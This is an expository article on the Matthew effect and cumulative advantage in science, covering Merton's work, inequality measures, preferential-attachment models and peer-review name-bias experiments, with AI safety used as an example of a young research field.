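# Cumulative advantage and the Matthew effect in new research fields, with AI safety as a case

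## The Matthew effect and the ideas it is confused with

The Matthew effect is the tendency of well-known scientists to receive more credit than lesser-known ones for comparable work. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in the 1960s after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given", which goes on to say that those who have little will lose even that. Sociologists have since extended the term to grants, jobs, journals and universities. They have often failed to distinguish between a bias in how people assign credit, a process in which early gains bring later ones, and the fact that a few people hold most of the citations or money.

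The difference matters when choosing a remedy. When a handful of researchers hold most of a field's citations, hiding names from reviewers might help if the cause is that readers favour familiar names, but it will change very little if those researchers did most of the good work.

### What the laureates reported

Merton based *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) largely on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman, a sociologist at Columbia University, had conducted with Nobel laureates in the United States for her 1965 doctoral dissertation. Her book *Scientific Elite* (1977), which grew out of this research, draws on interviews with 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the country.

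The laureates repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little, even when their contributions are similar. "The world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit," a physicist remarked. They described this happening with joint papers, where readers remember the famous name and forget the others, and with independent multiple discoveries, where two scientists reach the same result without knowing of each other's work.

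One laureate told of a scientist who had an idea for an experiment but could find nobody to carry it out. Others later did the experiment, became famous and won the Nobel Prize, and the man who had thought of it first is now, in the laureate's words, "a footnote". The example is imperfect, since the winners did work that he had not done, and Merton presents it only as an approximation to the pattern. A second laureate recalled that as a young physicist he was irritated when a famous man got the credit for something obvious that he himself had also worked out. Now that he was famous, he suspected that people were crediting him with other people's ideas. Merton saw a rough justice in this, since the later error made up for the earlier one, but he conceded in a note that the two errors can cancel only for scientists who eventually become famous.

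Merton argued that the laureates' testimony can be trusted because they gain from the effect and so have no grievance to air. This is a fair point, and he could also cite less eminent scientists in another sociologist's sample who had reported the same thing. But interviews cannot show how often credit is misallocated or by how much, and they rely on the speaker to judge which contributions were comparable. Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, calls Merton's documentation mostly anecdotal but adds that later citation studies confirmed the effect.

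*The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (Merton, 1988) summarises one of those studies, by the sociologist Stephen Cole. Cole compared papers of roughly equal quality by American physicists and found that those by physicists with bigger reputations were more likely to be cited within a year of publication. He measured quality by the citations a paper received later, but reputation may increase those too. If it does, the famous physicists' papers were somewhat weaker than the papers he matched them with, and his comparison understates the effect.

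The 1968 paper that introduced the Matthew effect listed Merton as its only author. When he reprinted it in 1973, he wrote that he had drawn on Zuckerman's material to such an extent that "clearly, the paper should have appeared under joint authorship", and he repeated the admission in 1988. Merton was the better known of the two when the paper was published. He held a named chair at Columbia, and she was three years past her doctorate.

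Merton thought that the effect harmed the careers of young scientists but helped science as a system of communication. No scientist can read everything. Surveys of the period found that any one chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers therefore look for cues, and the author's name is an easy one to check. In a study by the American Psychological Association, the identity of the authors accounted for between 15 and 23 per cent of psychologists' behaviour in choosing articles. A new idea is therefore more likely to circulate quickly if it appears under a known name. Merton added that the expectation that a paper will be important is partly self-fulfilling, because people who expect this read the paper more carefully and so get more out of it.

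The benefit becomes a harm when readers defer to the author's name and stop judging the work, and Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees did this. *The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) observes that scientists, including those who benefit from it, think of the effect as a pathology, and asks why they still give credit this way.

### Two chemists and one result

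Suppose two chemists, Adler and Brandt, independently publish the same result in the same month. Adler runs a famous laboratory, while Brandt finished her doctorate last year.

Adler's *status* is his standing among other chemists before they read his paper. The sociologists Stephen Cole and Jonathan Cole measured something close to this by asking more than 1,300 American physicists whether they were familiar with the work of 120 named colleagues. Merton reports a score of 85 per cent for Nobel laureates, 72 for other members of the National Academy of Sciences and 17 for physicists without any award. The laureates may well have earned their score, but status is different from the quality of a given piece of work, since a laureate can write a poor paper.

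The *Matthew effect* occurs if chemists now cite Adler for the result and overlook Brandt. Their contributions are the same, so quality cannot explain the difference in credit. Merton relied heavily on multiple discoveries and joint papers because, in other cases, someone can always reply that the famous scientist's work was better.

*Cumulative advantage* develops over the following years. Merton defined it in 1988 as the process by which initial advantages of training, position and resources bring further advantages, widening the gap between the haves and the have-nots until something checks it. The credit helps Adler win a grant, which pays for two more assistants, who help produce the next paper. Meanwhile, Brandt has to support his grant applications with an article that nobody has noticed.

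Biased credit can start cumulative advantage, but so can other things. If both chemists had been equally obscure and a funder with money for only one of them had tossed a coin, the winner could have pulled ahead in the same way. Merton's example of advantage without fame is precocity. Schools and universities give scholarships to students who are ahead for their age, and a slow developer of greater eventual ability may have left education before that ability shows. The Matthew effect also doesn't have to lead to cumulative advantage. Brandt might lose the credit for this one result and still get a good post from a department that reads her papers with care.

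*Concentration*, finally, is how unequally something is distributed at one moment, whatever the cause. Suppose Adler has 50 citations and Brandt has 5. These counts alone don't show why. Readers may have favoured Adler's name, or an early grant may have brought him further advantages. Or perhaps neither happened, and Adler, who is more able or works longer hours, has published ten good papers to Brandt's one and received the credit each deserved. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, mention the "sacred spark" hypothesis that some scientists are superb from the very beginning.

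A prize with few winners also concentrates honour, even if its judges are unbiased and make no mistakes, and the candidates are equally able. The French Academy has forty seats, and Merton borrowed the phrase "the forty-first chair" for people of equal talent who never got one, among them Descartes, Molière and Proust. Some of those omissions were mistakes, but Merton thought most followed from the fixed number of seats.

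Researchers use these terms less consistently than the example does. Kwiek and Roszka observe that Merton focused on credit and recognition, and that later citation research also applied his term to the prestige of institutions and journals. *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* (Bask and Bask, 2015) defines cumulative advantage as something that happens within one person's life, and the Matthew effect as the process that makes different people's lives diverge. This differs from Merton's usage, but it helps show that two people can both gain year after year while the gap between them shrinks, if the one who started behind gains faster. Evidence that success helped Adler therefore does not by itself show that inequality in his field is growing.

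### Telling the process from the outcome

Inequality measured at a single point in time can have several causes, so sociologists have looked for the way cumulative advantage would change it over time. Paul Allison and John Stewart proposed the best-known test in 1974. If each success makes the next more likely, inequality among researchers who began their careers together should rise with career age. They sorted about two thousand American scientists by career age and found, as Merton reports, that inequality in both recent publications and citations rose clearly from the younger groups to the older. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) applies the same test to newer data and finds the pattern considerably stronger for publications than for numbers of coauthors.

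The evidence is weaker than it first looks. Allison and Stewart compared people of different ages at one date instead of following them through their careers. When Allison and two colleagues examined real cohorts of chemists and biochemists in 1982, inequality in publications did grow with age, but inequality in citations did not, and Merton had no explanation for that. Growing inequality in publications could also have a cause other than cumulative advantage. Merton and Zuckerman had argued that less productive scientists tend to move out of research into other roles, including administration. A cohort becomes more unequal as more of its members stop publishing, whether they left for lack of recognition, which would be cumulative advantage, or because they preferred the other job.

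The youngest researchers already differ a good deal in output. Kwiek and Roszka point out that advantages built up over a career cannot explain differences at its start.

Universities show similar inequalities. In Merton's 1968 figures, six American universities produced 22 per cent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69 per cent of the doctoral graduates who later won a Nobel Prize. These universities may have made their students better or attracted the best students, and Merton thought they did both.

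Twenty years later he also asked why such universities had not ended up with everything. He speculated that ambitious young scientists dislike working in the shadow of their elders, that smaller universities can put their limited money into a few strong departments, and that governments face democratic pressure to spread funds around. His two papers allow a rough check. Ten institutions received 38 per cent of federal support in 1962, and ten universities received about 28 per cent of federal support for academic research and development in 1981. The two figures may not cover quite the same money, so the fall is uncertain, but they show no sign of runaway growth.

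### Measuring concentration

Science is very unequal by almost any count. Merton cites the finding that in various disciplines, 5 or 6 per cent of the scientists who publish write about half of the papers. Kwiek and Roszka report that in Poland the most productive 10 per cent of scientists produce about half of the country's output and the top 1 per cent about a tenth, and that these proportions have hardly changed in three decades.

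Figures of this kind are *top shares*, the fraction of a total that the largest holders have. Three other measures are common, and a small example shows how they work. Suppose five researchers have 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 citations, 100 in all. The top 20 per cent of the group is one researcher, whose share is 50 per cent.

The *Gini coefficient* is the sum of the differences between each pair of researchers, divided by their average times the square of the number of researchers. Here the differences (30 between the first and the second, 35 between the first and the third, and so on) add up to 200, and the divisor is 20 × 25 = 500, so the coefficient is 0.40. Perfect equality gives 0. With five people, the highest possible value is 0.80, when one of them has everything, and this maximum approaches 1 as the group grows.

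The *Herfindahl index* is the sum of the squared shares:

0.50² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.325

The index equals 1 if one holder has everything. Its inverse, the *effective number*, is easier to picture. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.325, or about 3.1, so these five researchers are as concentrated as a field of roughly three equal ones. Squaring gives the big holders most of the weight. A holder with half of the total contributes 0.25 to the index, so the effective number cannot exceed 4, however many small holders there are.

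The measures can disagree. Suppose that five more researchers join, none of whom has any citations yet.

| Measure | Five researchers | With five uncited newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Top share (leading 20 per cent) | 50% | 70% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Effective number | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The field is now far more unequal by two of the four measures, even though nobody has gained or lost a citation. The top share jumps because the leading 20 per cent now consists of two people. All four measures would also stay the same if the researchers swapped places every year, so a steady figure like the Polish one does not by itself show that the same people stay at the top.

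### New fields and AI safety

Merton's laureates worked in old disciplines with established journals and prizes. A new field has few members, few funders and no settled standards for telling good work from bad. If scientists rely on an author's reputation when they cannot check everything, they may rely on it even more when they disagree about how to check. But a field's small size could also weaken the Matthew effect, since in a field of fifty people everyone can read a newcomer's paper.

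AI safety is a young field of this kind. It aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially advanced ones, but its researchers disagree about its boundaries. Some would include most work on making today's systems reliable, while others would include only work on future systems that people might be unable to control. Any measure of how concentrated the field's citations are depends on where the boundary is drawn. Including many researchers with few citations will raise the Gini coefficient but barely change the effective number. If the wider boundary instead adds a second group of well-cited researchers, the effective number will rise and the field will look less dependent on its leading names.

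## How small early leads grow into large ones

In a new field, a researcher with three citations may be among the best known. Whether that lead grows or fades depends on how closely later readers follow earlier ones. The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of this process, in which two people of equal merit can end up with very different numbers of citations.

### Two equal researchers

An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it to the urn along with a new ball of the same colour, and draws again. To model citations this way, suppose that Adler and Brandt, the two chemists from the earlier example, are now equally able and equally unknown, with one citation each. Each new citation goes to one of them, with a probability equal to that chemist's share of the citations so far.

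Adler and Brandt are equally likely to get the first new citation. If Adler gets it, he leads 2 to 1 and has a two-thirds chance of getting the next. He therefore reaches 3 to 1 with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Brandt is just as likely to lead 3 to 1, which leaves a probability of 1/3 for a tie. After a third new citation there are four possible scores, each with probability 1/4. In general, any one sequence in which Adler gets k of the first n new citations has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) for every k.

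Adler's long-run share is therefore uniformly distributed, so it is as likely to lie between 0 and 10 per cent as between 45 and 55 per cent. He ends with over 80 per cent of the citations a fifth of the time, and Brandt does too, which means one of them ends up with that large a share in about 40 per cent of cases. If a fair coin toss had decided each citation, both would have ended very close to half.

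If both start with ten citations, the chance that either ends with over 80 per cent of the total drops to about 0.3 per cent, because under the same rule each new citation matters less. When each starts with one citation, the first new one lifts its recipient's share from 50 to 67 per cent and gives that chemist a 75 per cent chance of being ahead in the long run. When each starts with ten, it lifts the share only to 52 per cent, and the chance of being ahead in the long run is 59 per cent. By the time the two have a thousand citations between them, another one shifts the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a gap produced by luck looks like a stable difference between the two chemists.

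A young field is like the urn with two balls, in that one well-timed paper or generous review can change who gets noticed for years. In an old field, the same event would have little effect among thousands of others. This holds only if researchers follow earlier citations, which they may not need to do in a very small field.

### Price's model of a growing literature

Pólya's urn has a fixed number of competitors, but a literature keeps growing, so Derek de Solla Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) adapted the urn to allow for new papers. Price also disliked how the original urn penalizes failure, since Brandt's chance of getting the next citation falls whenever Adler gains one. He thought this matched the harsher half of Merton's verse but not the data, because nothing happens to a paper when it goes uncited for a month.

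In his simplest version, every author has a separate urn with one red and one black ball. A red draw is a success and adds another red ball, while a black draw ends the game. Half of the authors succeed on the first draw, two thirds of those succeed a second time, and three quarters of those succeed a third time. The fraction with exactly n successes is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so half have none, a sixth have one and a twelfth have two. For large n, this fraction falls roughly as 1/n².

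For citations, Price let new papers arrive continually. He counted a paper's publication as its first success, so that a paper with k citations attracts new ones in proportion to k + 1. Without the extra 1, an uncited paper could never receive its first citation. Suppose that each new paper cites m earlier ones on average. When the literature contains n papers, their weights add up to n(m + 1), and a paper with k citations can expect m(k + 1)/(n(m + 1)) more from the next paper to appear. Papers move up from k − 1 to k citations and from k to k + 1. If the proportion of papers at each level is to stay constant while the literature grows, the fraction p_k with k citations must satisfy

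p_k / p_(k−1) = k / (k + 2 + 1/m)

For large k, this makes p_k follow a power law, proportional to k^−(2 + 1/m). (Price uses m for the inverse of this quantity.) With ten references per paper, the exponent is 2.1, and papers with 100 citations are a little over four times as common as papers with 200. The same ratio holds between 1,000 and 2,000, so the rule normally produces a few papers with enormous counts.

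Price checked the exponent against the Science Citation Index, a database of who cites whom. An index covering a short period records few citations per paper, so the exponent should be larger. He expected about 3 for a one-year index and found 3.2 in a computer count of almost 1.9 million papers. For five years, he expected a little over 2 and found 2.1. The fit was worse for the quarterly index, where he expected about 6 and found 5.3. He suggested that his hand-counted sample might be too small, or that publication should count as something other than one success.

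In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert independently proposed a similar rule for networks, and most researchers now use their name for it, *preferential attachment*.

### When attachment is stronger, or papers differ

Price assumed that a paper's chance of being cited again rises in direct proportion to its citations plus one. Perc (2014), in *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, reviews the more general case, in which the chance rises in proportion to k^γ, where k is the current count. Growth is proportional when γ is 1. If γ is less than 1, a lead still helps, but by less, and the largest counts are rarer than a power law implies. In an urn model with two researchers, their shares would even drift back towards equality. If γ is greater than 1, a single paper or person eventually gets almost everything.

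Suppose there are two researchers and γ = 2. Once Adler leads 2 to 1, the weights are 4 and 1, so his chance of getting the next citation is 4 in 5. At 3 to 1 it is 9 in 10. Multiplying these chances over all later citations gives about 0.54, so whoever gets the first citation has a better than even chance of getting every later one. In the ordinary urn, that chance shrinks towards zero as citations accumulate.

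To estimate γ, researchers group papers or people by how much they already have and compare how fast each group gains more. Perc describes one such analysis of co-authorship by the physicist Mark Newman. A scientist's chance of gaining a new co-author rose in proportion to the number of existing ones, but only up to about 150 in physics and 600 in biomedicine. Nobody can work with an unlimited number of people, but citations have no such limit because they require no work from the person being cited.

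Papers also differ in what network researchers call *fitness*, the rate at which a paper attracts citations compared with another that already has the same number. *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017) points out that under preferential attachment alone, older items should have more citations on average. A latecomer with higher fitness can catch up, but it may take a long time. Suppose that Adler has ten citations and Brandt has one, and that new citations go to each in proportion to citations held times fitness. If Brandt's work has twice the fitness of Adler's, she will on average draw level when each has about 100 citations. If its fitness is 20 per cent higher, she will need about a million. No chemist gets a million citations, so an early lead can permanently hide a real but moderate difference in quality.

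Fitness does not have to mean quality either. Nettasinghe, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations*, combine preferential attachment with a tendency to cite people from one's own group. In their model, an author picks a candidate to cite partly by existing citations, then cites that person with a probability that depends on the person's group. They prove that if preferential attachment is weak enough, each group's share of citations settles at the same value whatever the starting point. Luck may therefore decide which individuals become famous, but it does not remove a bias against a group. They also find that recruiting more members of the disadvantaged group often does not close the gap.

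### The advantage of arriving first

If citations bring more citations, the earliest papers have a head start that later ones can hardly make up. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out how large it should be. He used Price's model with a constant r in place of the 1, which changes the power-law exponent to α = 2 + r/m. If t is a paper's place in the order of publication, from 0 for the first to 1 for the latest, its expected number of citations is

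r(t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1)

In Newman's model, a paper's expected number of citations grows without limit as its publication time, t, approaches 0, the start of the field. Newman attributes this to the first papers being "the only game in town". Authors have to cite something, so they cite the few papers that exist, and preferential attachment then preserves those papers' lead.

He tested the formula on 2,407 physics papers about the theory of networks, published between 1998 and 2008. He chose r = 6.38 and α = 2.28 to fit the overall spread of citations, without using publication order. With these values, a paper one hundredth of the way through the publication sequence should have about 225 citations, and one halfway through between 4 and 5. The real averages followed the curve closely. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26, and the last tenth 0.08.

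The last group had had hardly any time to collect citations, so the drop from 101 to 26 is more informative. Even that drop may be somewhat inflated, because Newman built his data set from five early, well-cited papers and the papers that cited them, which guarantees those five many citations.

*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) makes an even stronger prediction about the first paper. In the economist Herbert Simon's model, each step either introduces a new item, with probability ρ, or adds to an existing one in proportion to its size. The first item should be 1/ρ times as large as the rest of the distribution would suggest. The test used Barabási and Albert's 1999 paper and 692 later papers with "scale-free networks" in their titles. The 1999 paper had 9.8 times as many citations as the trend among the others implied, and the model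 predicted about 9.5. The match is striking, but it comes from a single paper, which also introduced the idea the others were about. Price had published the mechanism 23 years earlier but was not the first mover in this literature, because hardly anyone in it was citing work from the social sciences.

Being first doesn't always help. Newman found a strong first-mover effect in the physics of strange matter, lasting over 24 years, but none in research on adult neural stem cells, where citations rose in step with a paper's age. He concluded that the stem-cell papers belonged to a larger, established literature, so the first of them had to compete with plenty of older work. If the same holds elsewhere, the founders of AI safety should enjoy a lasting advantage only to the extent that the field's papers mainly cite one another rather than machine learning papers in general.

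Some late papers also did far better than the model predicts. Newman found them by comparing each paper with others from about the same date. The most cited paper in the network data, from 1998, had 2,623 citations and was 7.1 standard deviations above the mean for its contemporaries. A 2006 paper on the evolution of cooperation had only 63 citations but was 7.2 standard deviations above the mean for its own. Readers had evidently noticed something in the 2006 paper besides its citation count, and a ranking by total citations would have missed the paper.

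### Why the distribution cannot reveal its cause

Price's urn shows that feedback can produce a very skewed distribution, but fixed differences in ability can produce exactly the same one. Suppose that each author's chance of following a success with another stays the same however many successes they have had, and that these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across authors. The fraction of authors with exactly n successes is again 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

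This is known as the identification problem, and more detailed data don't necessarily solve it. Suppose there are many pairs like Adler and Brandt, and citations follow Pólya's urn in half of them. In the other half, one chemist is better than the other, and each new citation goes to Adler with a fixed probability, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the pairs. Any given sequence of citations is then as likely in one half as in the other. The usual way of measuring preferential attachment can't distinguish them either. In the half with fixed abilities, Adler is usually the better chemist in the pairs where he already has many citations, so his chance of getting the next one rises with his total just as it does in the urn. An analyst would therefore find the same preferential attachment in both halves, even if readers in the second half had never looked at a citation count.

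Perc accepts that many processes can generate a power law. He still thinks there is a strong case that the Matthew effect is responsible in many instances, but that case cannot be based on how well a power law fits the data.

The sociologists Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich reviewed this literature in 2006 and found that their colleagues used "cumulative advantage" in several senses. In the strict sense, what people have now directly raises what they gain next, as with compound interest. In weaker senses, a lasting characteristic, such as the university where someone trained, keeps producing gains that add up. If Adler's training brings him five more citations a year than Brandt gets, he will be 50 ahead after ten years, although no citation has led to another. If Brandt then gained ten extra citations by accident, those ten would attract more under the strict kind of cumulative advantage,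 whereas under the weaker kind she would remain exactly ten better off.

Researchers had hoped that growing inequality within a cohort would reveal strict cumulative advantage. But Allison, Long and Krauze (1982), in *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, showed that a mathematical model of cumulative advantage does not imply growing inequality. If Adler has 20 citations, Brandt has 10 and both totals grow by 10 per cent a year, Adler will always have twice as many as Brandt, and the Gini coefficient will not change. Inequality rises in the model when people differ in how fast their advantages accumulate. Among the chemists and biochemists in the study, inequality in publications grew, but inequality in citations stayed flat, and Merton could not explain the flat figures. The model shows that they are compatible with cumulative advantage, while the growing inequality in publications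 may partly reflect differences between the scientists themselves.

Measured inequality also depends on how citations are counted. According to Lietz, Jadidi and colleagues (2024), in *Individual and gender inequality in computer science*, inequality in the 1982 data was stable for citations added up over a whole career but increased for citations within a moving window of years. They followed about 300,000 computer scientists who began publishing between 1970 and 2000 through the first fifteen years of their careers. In career totals, publications grew more unequal with age but citations did not, as in chemistry. Citations were still more unequal than publications, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83 after fifteen years, compared with 0.68.

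Lietz and colleagues also conclude that the Matthew effect in computer science has become stronger over the decades. They explain that researchers usually measure the effect by how well past achievement predicts present achievement, but lasting ability would produce the same pattern. To separate the effect from ability, researchers need cases of early success that are unrelated to ability. Experimenters can create such cases by putting a famous name on a paper or by letting the same songs compete in several separate audiences, as in the Music Lab study of song downloads.

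## Whether a famous name changes how work is judged

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how much an author's name affects reviewers, using a paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua on why markets for resaleable assets are unstable. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations by the end of 2021, while Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name at all.

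### One manuscript under two names

The experimenters also varied whether the invitation email named the author. Everyone at a given institution got the same version, so that colleagues who compared notes would not notice a difference. The experiment produced 534 reviews.

| Name the reviewers saw | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua, on the manuscript only | 101 | 65% | 10% |
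| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith, on the manuscript only | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| Inoua, in the invitation and on the manuscript | 114 | 52% | 18% |
| Smith, in the invitation and on the manuscript | 107 | 19% | 51% |

The first three rows are the cleanest comparison, because all of these reviewers agreed to review before they saw a name. Showing Smith's name more than halved the rejection rate, while showing Inoua's raised it by 17 percentage points. These recommendations matter because 93 per cent of the papers this journal sends back for revision after the first round are eventually published there.

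The name also affected the answers to more specific questions. About a fifth of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name agreed that the paper's information was new, and about a fifth agreed that the data supported its conclusions. Among those who saw Smith's name, about 60 per cent agreed with each statement.

When the invitation itself named Inoua, reviewers rejected his paper only slightly more often than the anonymous version, and the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers who agreed to review an unknown author's paper seem to have been more lenient. Smith kept his advantage, and 39 per cent of the researchers who replied agreed to review when the invitation named him, compared with 29 per cent when it named Inoua. At a journal that names authors in its invitations, anonymous review would therefore have hurt Smith a lot and helped Inoua only a little.

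The study used a single paper in a single field, and few reviewers face a contrast as extreme as that between a laureate and a novice. The reviewers knew they were taking part in a study of peer review, but not how it was designed. Huber and colleagues add that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so racial discrimination may account for part of the gap.

Earlier experiments had similar results. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes one in which an orthopaedics journal sent reviewers a fabricated paper under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 reviewers who responded, those who could see the names were more favourable.

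A better-known experiment from 1982 is less convincing. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors and institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under their original names, so some of the rejections may reflect only disagreement among reviewers. When NIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees, the results implied that a second selection would keep only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers accepted in the first.

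An author's university seems to matter less than personal fame. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts in a survey, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either made a difference. The scientists might have behaved differently if they had been reviewing full papers for publication.

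### Reviewing with and without names

In *single-blind* review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors don't know who the reviewers are. In *double-blind* review, neither side knows. Tomkins and colleagues compared the two at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into a single-blind group and a double-blind group, and assigned each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each group.

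They estimated each paper's quality from the double-blind reviewers' scores, then tested whether single-blind reviewers were more likely to recommend a paper by a famous author than its estimated quality would predict. They counted authors as famous if they had at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least a hundred publications overall. Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.63. Having an author at a top university multiplied the odds by 1.58, and having one at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied them by 2.10. A paper that would otherwise have a 25 per cent chance of a positive review would have about a 35 per cent chance with a famous author or one at a top university, and about a 41 per cent chance with one at any of the four companies.

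Names also influenced which papers people offered to review. Single-blind reviewers volunteered for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for double-blind reviewers, and they preferred papers from top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have differed in how much a given paper interested them, as well as in what they knew about its authors. The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it can't show how names affected the final decisions.

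The statistics have a more serious problem. Suppose that papers by famous authors have an average quality of 6 out of 10 and papers by other authors an average of 4. Suppose also that the error in the double-blind score varies as much as true quality does within each group. If two papers both get a blind score of 6, the best estimate for the famous author's paper is 6. For the other paper it is only 5, because a score so far above its group's average is probably partly due to lenient reviewers. A single-blind reviewer who ignored the names and judged both papers perfectly would on average give the famous author's paper one point more, and the analysis would count that point as bias.

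*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that the test used at WSDM can report a nonexistent bias at least half of the time, even when researchers set it to do so in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. The WSDM scores were noisy enough for this problem to matter, since the correlation between two double-blind reviewers of the same paper was only 0.38. The WSDM reviewers may still have been biased, but the multipliers could be too high.

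The economist Rebecca Blank avoided this problem in a larger experiment by assigning papers at random. Between 1987 and 1989, she split 1,498 *American Economic Review* submissions between single-blind and double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues, acceptance rates for authors at the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions did not differ significantly between the two systems. Authors at institutions in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. A simple preference for prestige does not easily explain this pattern, which supports the impression that universities matter less than personal fame.

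Other studies compare review systems without running an experiment. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examines 5,027 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018. The most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly after the switch, though other things may have changed at ICLR that year. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 71 computer science conferences and finds that authors new to a conference had a smaller share of its papers where review was single-blind. This may be partly because conferences that welcome newcomers are more inclined to hide names.

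Anonymity is also imperfect. Hill and Provost built software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent for authors with at least a hundred publications. Reviewers' guesses are often wrong, but many authors now post drafts online before submission, where reviewers can find them. The American Economic Association abandoned double-blind review in 2011 partly for this reason. The most famous authors are probably the easiest to recognise, so double-blind review may work least well for those whose names influence reviewers most.

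### Papers that were finished before their authors became famous

Once a paper is published, experimenters can't control which author's name its readers see. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, looked instead for a moment when an author's status suddenly changed but the work stayed the same. Being appointed an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American funder of biomedical research, is a major honour given to few scientists. It also brings a large research budget, which may make investigators' later papers better. The economists therefore followed citations to papers that the investigators had published before their appointment.

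They paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes but had not become HHMI investigators. The two papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year, had a similar number of authors, and had been cited at nearly the same rate until the appointment. If the HHMI investigator's paper was then cited more often than its match, the likely cause was the investigator's new status.

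On average, the HHMI papers gained very little. The effect came mostly from papers published in the year before the appointment, which received 24 more citations over the next ten years than the papers they were matched with, which averaged 68. That would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. In *The HHMI Bump*, a report on the published version of the study, Grant gives a boost of only 12 per cent for papers published just before the award, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Papers that were two years old at the time of the appointment had no visible gain.

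Among the recent papers, the gain was about twice as large for those in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers that drew on several fields or covered newer topics, and for investigators who were younger or less eminent when appointed. Azoulay and colleagues found no significant effect for papers on older topics. They conclude that status matters most when readers are unsure how good the work is. Names should therefore influence readers especially strongly in a new research field, where most topics are recent, although the evidence comes from new topics within established life sciences.

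The matching is also least reliable for the recent papers. A paper published a year before the appointment has had little time to collect citations, so two papers with similar early records may differ in quality. If the selection committee chose a scientist because of a promising new paper, that paper might have done better than its match even without the award. Azoulay and colleagues checked that citations from the scientific elite, from which HHMI draws its committees, did not explain the gain, but the committee's good judgement could still explain it. On the other hand, the comparison group consisted entirely of prizewinners, and the gap between a famous scientist and an unknown one could be larger.

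Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack relied on chance instead of matching in a 2011 study of internet standards. Engineers submit proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops these standards, and the author list sometimes hides names behind "et al.". According to Azoulay and colleagues, Simcoe and Waguespack found that people were less likely to download a proposal if "et al." hid a high-status author than if it hid a low-status one. If the hiding was effectively random, the quality of the proposals can't explain this. But downloads measure only whether people chose to open a document, and they may have judged it fairly once they read it.

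### Well-connected authors in machine learning

In *Beyond Content*, Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 17,942 papers from NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and ICLR, conferences in machine learning, the field closest to AI safety. They linked co-authors in a network and measured each author's *centrality*. On the measures that worked best, an author is central if few steps separate them from most other authors.

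They trained a language model to predict a paper's citation rank among papers from the same year, using its title, abstract, conference and date. Adding the authors' centrality reduced the prediction error by 2.4 to 4.8 per cent, depending on the statistical method. In a separate regression, it raised the share of variation explained only from 60.5 to 60.8 per cent. Centrality therefore adds some information about citations beyond what is in the text, but not very much.

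Jie and colleagues' data cannot establish their conclusion that the effect of centrality persists "independently of research substance". They controlled for the title and abstract, but papers with similar abstracts can differ greatly in how carefully their experiments were done. Well-connected researchers may have better collaborators or more computing power. They may also tell more people about their work, which would increase its citations even if nobody judged it by the author's name. Jie and colleagues measured centrality before each paper came out, so the paper's own citations can't have produced it, but the researcher's past ability could have produced both the centrality and the citations.

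In the experiment with Smith and Inoua, by contrast, every reviewer had the same manuscript, so only the name or chance could explain the difference. The machine learning result could also understate the influence of names. If a topic is popular because famous people work on it, the language model will attribute to the text some of the citations that their fame attracted.

### The name as evidence

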